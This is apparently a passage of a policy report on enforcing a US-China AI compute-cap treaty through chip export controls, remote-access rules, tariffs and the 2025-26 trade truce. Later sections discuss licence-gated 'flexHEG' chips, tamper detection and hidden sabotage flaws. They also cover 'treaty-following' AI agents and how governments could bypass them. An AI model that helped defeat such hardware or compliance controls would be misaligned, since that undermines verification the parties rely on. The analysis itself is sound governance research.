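Negotiators would do better to suspend controls on finished chips and leave the controls on chip-making machines in force. A delivered machine goes on making chips for years, while a delivered chip adds only its own computing power. Epoch AI expects American controls to keep SMIC, the company that manufactures Huawei's chips, from moving beyond a process equivalent to 5 nanometres until at least the end of the decade. If the example agreement lifted the controls on machines for three years, restoring them could not undo the progress SMIC had made.

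Rented computing is the quickest benefit to withdraw, because the chips sit in another country. The Institute for Progress expects about 24 percent of China's computing capacity to come from overseas data centres by the end of 2026, three-quarters of it in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, relaying a Deutsche Welle report. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total, including rented capacity, at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. On these two estimates, Chinese companies could lose the equivalent of roughly 670,000 H100s within days. This figure is rough because the estimates may define capacity differently.

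The United States already has a rule that could serve as this penalty. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to data centres anywhere that give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

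The rule also applies to some chips that have already left the United States. A foreign data centre that later starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold needs American authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Washington can therefore influence how chips are used after delivery, at least where their owners want to keep buying from American suppliers. It has much less influence over chips inside China.

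At the speeds assumed for the example agreement, 750 chips would take more than ten years to reach the cap. The new rule therefore restricts far more than large training runs, and China would gain a lot if the United States suspended it. Restoring the rule after a breach would hurt data-centre operators in countries such as Malaysia that had broken no promise, and those countries' governments might resist.

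### Markets and safety research

Such resistance could lead Washington to penalize third countries by limiting their access to the US market. The Commerce Department says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The parties to an AI agreement could also impose tariffs directly on a violator.

Tariffs hurt buyers in the country that imposes them. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* cites McKinsey's finding that American imports from China fell by about $130 billion in 2025, and that other suppliers replaced roughly two-thirds of the lost imports. Laptops from Southeast Asia cost on average 20 percent more than the Chinese ones they replaced. Mint also describes research on the 2018–19 trade conflict, in which affected American firms took three years on average to find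 a new Asian supplier. Many firms that have paid to switch may not return when the tariffs end. If they don't, a new tariff threat would put less trade at risk, and a promise to lift tariffs would be worth less to the exporter.

Joint safety research seems a natural benefit to share under an AI agreement, and American and Chinese officials have already discussed exchanging methods for testing advanced models. Withdrawing it would be a weak penalty, though, because a violator would keep everything it had already learned. Losing the research would also make the violator more likely to miss a dangerous flaw in its next model, which could harm the other parties as well, so they would have good reason to continue the cooperation even after a serious breach.

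### What a cut-off cannot take back

A trained model is a file that a company can copy. A model with a trillion parameters, about two terabytes, fits on a portable drive. The parties could promise to resume chip exports once the violator deleted a prohibited model, but inspectors could not prove that nobody had kept a copy. Restored export controls can still limit how widely a company uses the model, because answering more questions at once takes more chips.

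In ordinary competition, a model loses its advantage within months as rivals train better ones. The example agreement would slow the rivals down. If everyone else stayed below 10^26 FLOP, they could catch up with a model trained on 3 × 10^26 FLOP only through better algorithms. At the rate of improvement Scher and colleagues cited for the MIRI draft, closing that threefold gap would take about a year. During that year, the violator would benefit from the other parties' compliance even while it was being penalized.

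Chips already delivered also keep working after a cut-off. Suppose a party has 1 million chips and adds 1 million a year, half of them imported. A year after imports stop, it has 1.5 million chips instead of 2 million, a quarter fewer. The shortfall never reaches half, however long the cut-off lasts, because the party keeps making its own chips.

| Time since the cut-off | Chips without a cut-off | Chips with a cut-off | Shortfall | Shortfall if smuggling replaces a third of lost imports |
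|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 million | 1.5 million | 25% | 17% |
| 2 years | 3 million | 2 million | 33% | 22% |
| 3 years | 4 million | 2.5 million | 38% | 25% |

Smuggling on that scale is plausible. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of the country's total computing power.

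The table understates the loss if newer chips are much better than older ones. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the party's imports and its own production both grew at that rate, the shortfall would still be 25 percent after one year but would reach 45 percent after three. A violator that made chips as slowly as Huawei does would lose more.

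Even so, a party with 1.5 million chips could complete a run at the cap in about two days, compared with a day and a half with 2 million, so the cut-off would barely delay a second breach. It would mainly cost the violator money and slow its growth over several years, and a government that expects a short lead to settle the contest will care little about that. Against such a government, the parties would need a way to stop it from using the chips it already has.

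### Chips that stop without a licence

One proposal is to build chips that work only while they hold a valid licence. Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs, in *Part III* of a report for the British research agency ARIA. Each AI chip would sit inside a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that could check what the chip was doing and enforce agreed rules. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would disable itself.

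In an agreement between rivals, the processor might need a new digital licence every 30 days, signed by several governments. After a confirmed breach, one or more of them would withhold their signatures. When the current licence expired, the processor would stop or be limited to a basic set of permitted uses. Penalties could be returned this way without customs officers or new export rules.

Suppose half of the first million chips in the earlier illustration were imports that needed such a licence. A cut-off would stop those 500,000 chips within a month. After a year the party would have 1 million working chips instead of 2 million, twice the loss under an export ban. If its own chips needed licences too, the other parties could stop all its chips.

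This power depends on who has to sign. If both the United States and China must sign every licence, either can stop every chip, including those in countries that have done nothing wrong. If either signature is enough, China can keep its own chips running after a breach. Licences could instead need any three of five signatures, but the United States and two allies could then shut down Chinese data centres by refusing to sign.

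Accidents matter as well. Suppose each government has a 1 percent chance in any month of failing to sign because of a dispute, a cyberattack or a technical fault. If two governments must both sign, the chance of at least one interruption in a year is 1 − 0.99^24, or about 21 percent. If signatures from any three of five governments are enough, the chance falls to about 0.01 percent, provided the failures are independent. They would not be independent in a political crisis, since allies would probably refuse together.

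Both sides would also have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could design it together, or that each could make its own security processor. Every output would then pass through both processors, and the device would lock if they disagreed. This second design might raise the cost of security from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's cost. Aarne and Petrie warn that having one bloc make the other's licence mechanism probably would not work, because the maker could hide a flaw that let it restrict the other's chips.

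Inspectors could look for sabotage by taking apart a random sample of finished devices. Aarne and Petrie give the example of testing one in a thousand. If someone had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into the supply, inspectors would have about a 63 percent chance of picking at least one (1 − 0.999^1000). With 5,000, the chance would exceed 99 percent. Inspectors would still have to recognise the tampering, and a violator trying only to smuggle a model out of a data centre might need just one compromised device.

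FlexHEGs are not ready for this purpose. Some of the parts exist in commercial security chips and open-source projects, but Aarne and Petrie think most commercial designs would not withstand attacks by a determined state. They expect engineers could scale up a basic version relatively quickly but would need more time to reach high assurance. Millions of existing chips lack FlexHEGs, so inspectors would still have to track those chips, and a government that feared a cut-off could stockpile them.

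The strongest objection is political. Few governments would let a rival decide each month whether their data centres keep running. The United States set up Pax Silica, whose members signed the November declaration, partly to reduce "coercive dependencies" on suppliers that could put pressure on it. A government worried about such dependencies would be unlikely to give China a veto over American chips. Scher and colleagues mention chips that need the other side's approval as an option but leave them out of the MIRI draft.

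A narrower penalty might be easier to accept. When a licence lapsed, chips could keep answering requests from hospitals and banks but lose the fast connections they need for large training runs. The violator would have to stop the prohibited work but could keep ordinary services running. Aarne and Petrie also consider a permanent baseline of permitted uses, which would limit what the governments signing the licences could take away. But each government would still have to believe that its rival had no hidden way to disable those uses too.

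### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Another idea is to build treaty compliance into the AI systems that governments use. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents (AI systems that pursue goals with little supervision) that would follow instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. An agent running a data centre would refuse an order to train a model above the cap. It would also refuse to falsify records for inspectors if the treaty prohibited that.

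Governments could also use such agents to restore penalties. An agent that processed export licences could stop issuing them on day 30, unless the parties had voted to keep the controls suspended. Officials would have to act openly to prevent this, as they would with a general licence that expires automatically.

If a treaty's wording were unclear, an American agent and a Chinese agent might disagree about whether the two companies in the earlier case, which each trained part of one model, had broken the cap. *Treaty-Following AI* considers having agents apply the ordinary rules of interpretation in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or having the parties write special rules and create a tribunal to settle disputes. It also recommends treating an agent's actions as those of the state that deployed it, so that a government could not blame its software for a breach.

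Developers already train models to follow written principles, and recent models can do a good deal of legal reasoning. But *Treaty-Following AI* makes its proposal conditional on solving the remaining technical and legal problems. One of these is alignment. A treaty-following agent would depend on a solution, yet many supporters of a compute cap want the cap because researchers have not found one. The idea is more promising for the weaker systems that a cap would still allow.

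A determined government could also avoid such agents by having engineers start the run themselves or by using a model without the restriction. To detect this, its rival would need to know which systems it used for which tasks, and governments guard that information closely. So treaty-following agents seem better suited to preventing careless breaches than planned ones.

The objection about a rival's approval applies less strongly here, since the treaty text would not change without each party's consent. It regains its force if agents must obey a joint tribunal, because a ruling could then change overnight how a country's own ministries and armed forces operate. Neither Washington nor Beijing would readily accept that.

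### The trade truce between the United States and China

The two governments already accept a milder dependence on each other's approval in trade. In Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, they agreed to suspend tariffs of 24 percent on each other's goods while keeping a 10 percent tariff, according to Bloomberg's *China extends pause on 24% US tariffs to January, keeps 10% rate*. China also suspended special port fees on American ships. Reuters reports in *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) that China paused a wide set of export controls on rare earths, industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology for a year.

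These suspensions were due to end in November 2026. Trump and Xi extended the tariff truce to 10 January 2027 when they met in September, and China extended its own measures to the same date on 9 November. China's separate suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States now runs to 27 January.

The truce combines features of snapback and a sunset clause. If the governments do nothing, the penalties return, as under snapback, but on a fixed date and without anyone alleging a breach. Each side can therefore use the date to demand better compliance. The United States agreed to the extension despite two complaints. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that China was meeting its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm products, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). CBS News reported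 that the White House also wanted rare-earth shipments to return to "appropriate levels".

Such short extensions make the suspensions less valuable to businesses. A manufacturer that needs gallium will not give up its alternative source if supplies are safe only until late January.

The American chip rule tested the truce a week after China's extension. China's commerce ministry called the rule a departure from what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Yet at the end of November China extended the suspension of its gallium ban. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* judges that bringing back the rare-earth controls would have wrecked the truce. China had much to lose from that. Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times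 as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States.

China's restraint suggests that mutual leverage can keep both governments from using their most damaging penalties, but that leverage did not stop Washington from adding a new restriction that the truce's suspensions did not cover. The evidence is also only a few weeks old, and China may be waiting for the G20 summit in Miami before deciding how to respond. All of these suspensions will come up for renewal again by the end of January.

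Domestic courts can also strike down a penalty. The US Supreme Court overturned Trump's emergency tariffs in 2026, and his administration plans to replace them with duties under a different law. China has warned that it may adjust its countermeasures in response. A party to an AI agreement would want to know that the other side's suspended penalty, and the power to restore it, rested on legal authority that courts are likely to uphold.

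The example agreement would also need a promise, which the truce seems to lack, that while the cap held, neither side would introduce a new restriction with much the same effect as one it had suspended. Otherwise the United States could keep its chip export controls suspended, as promised, and still limit China's computing power through a rule on data centres in Malaysia. China could similarly restrict a mineral that the agreement had not listed.
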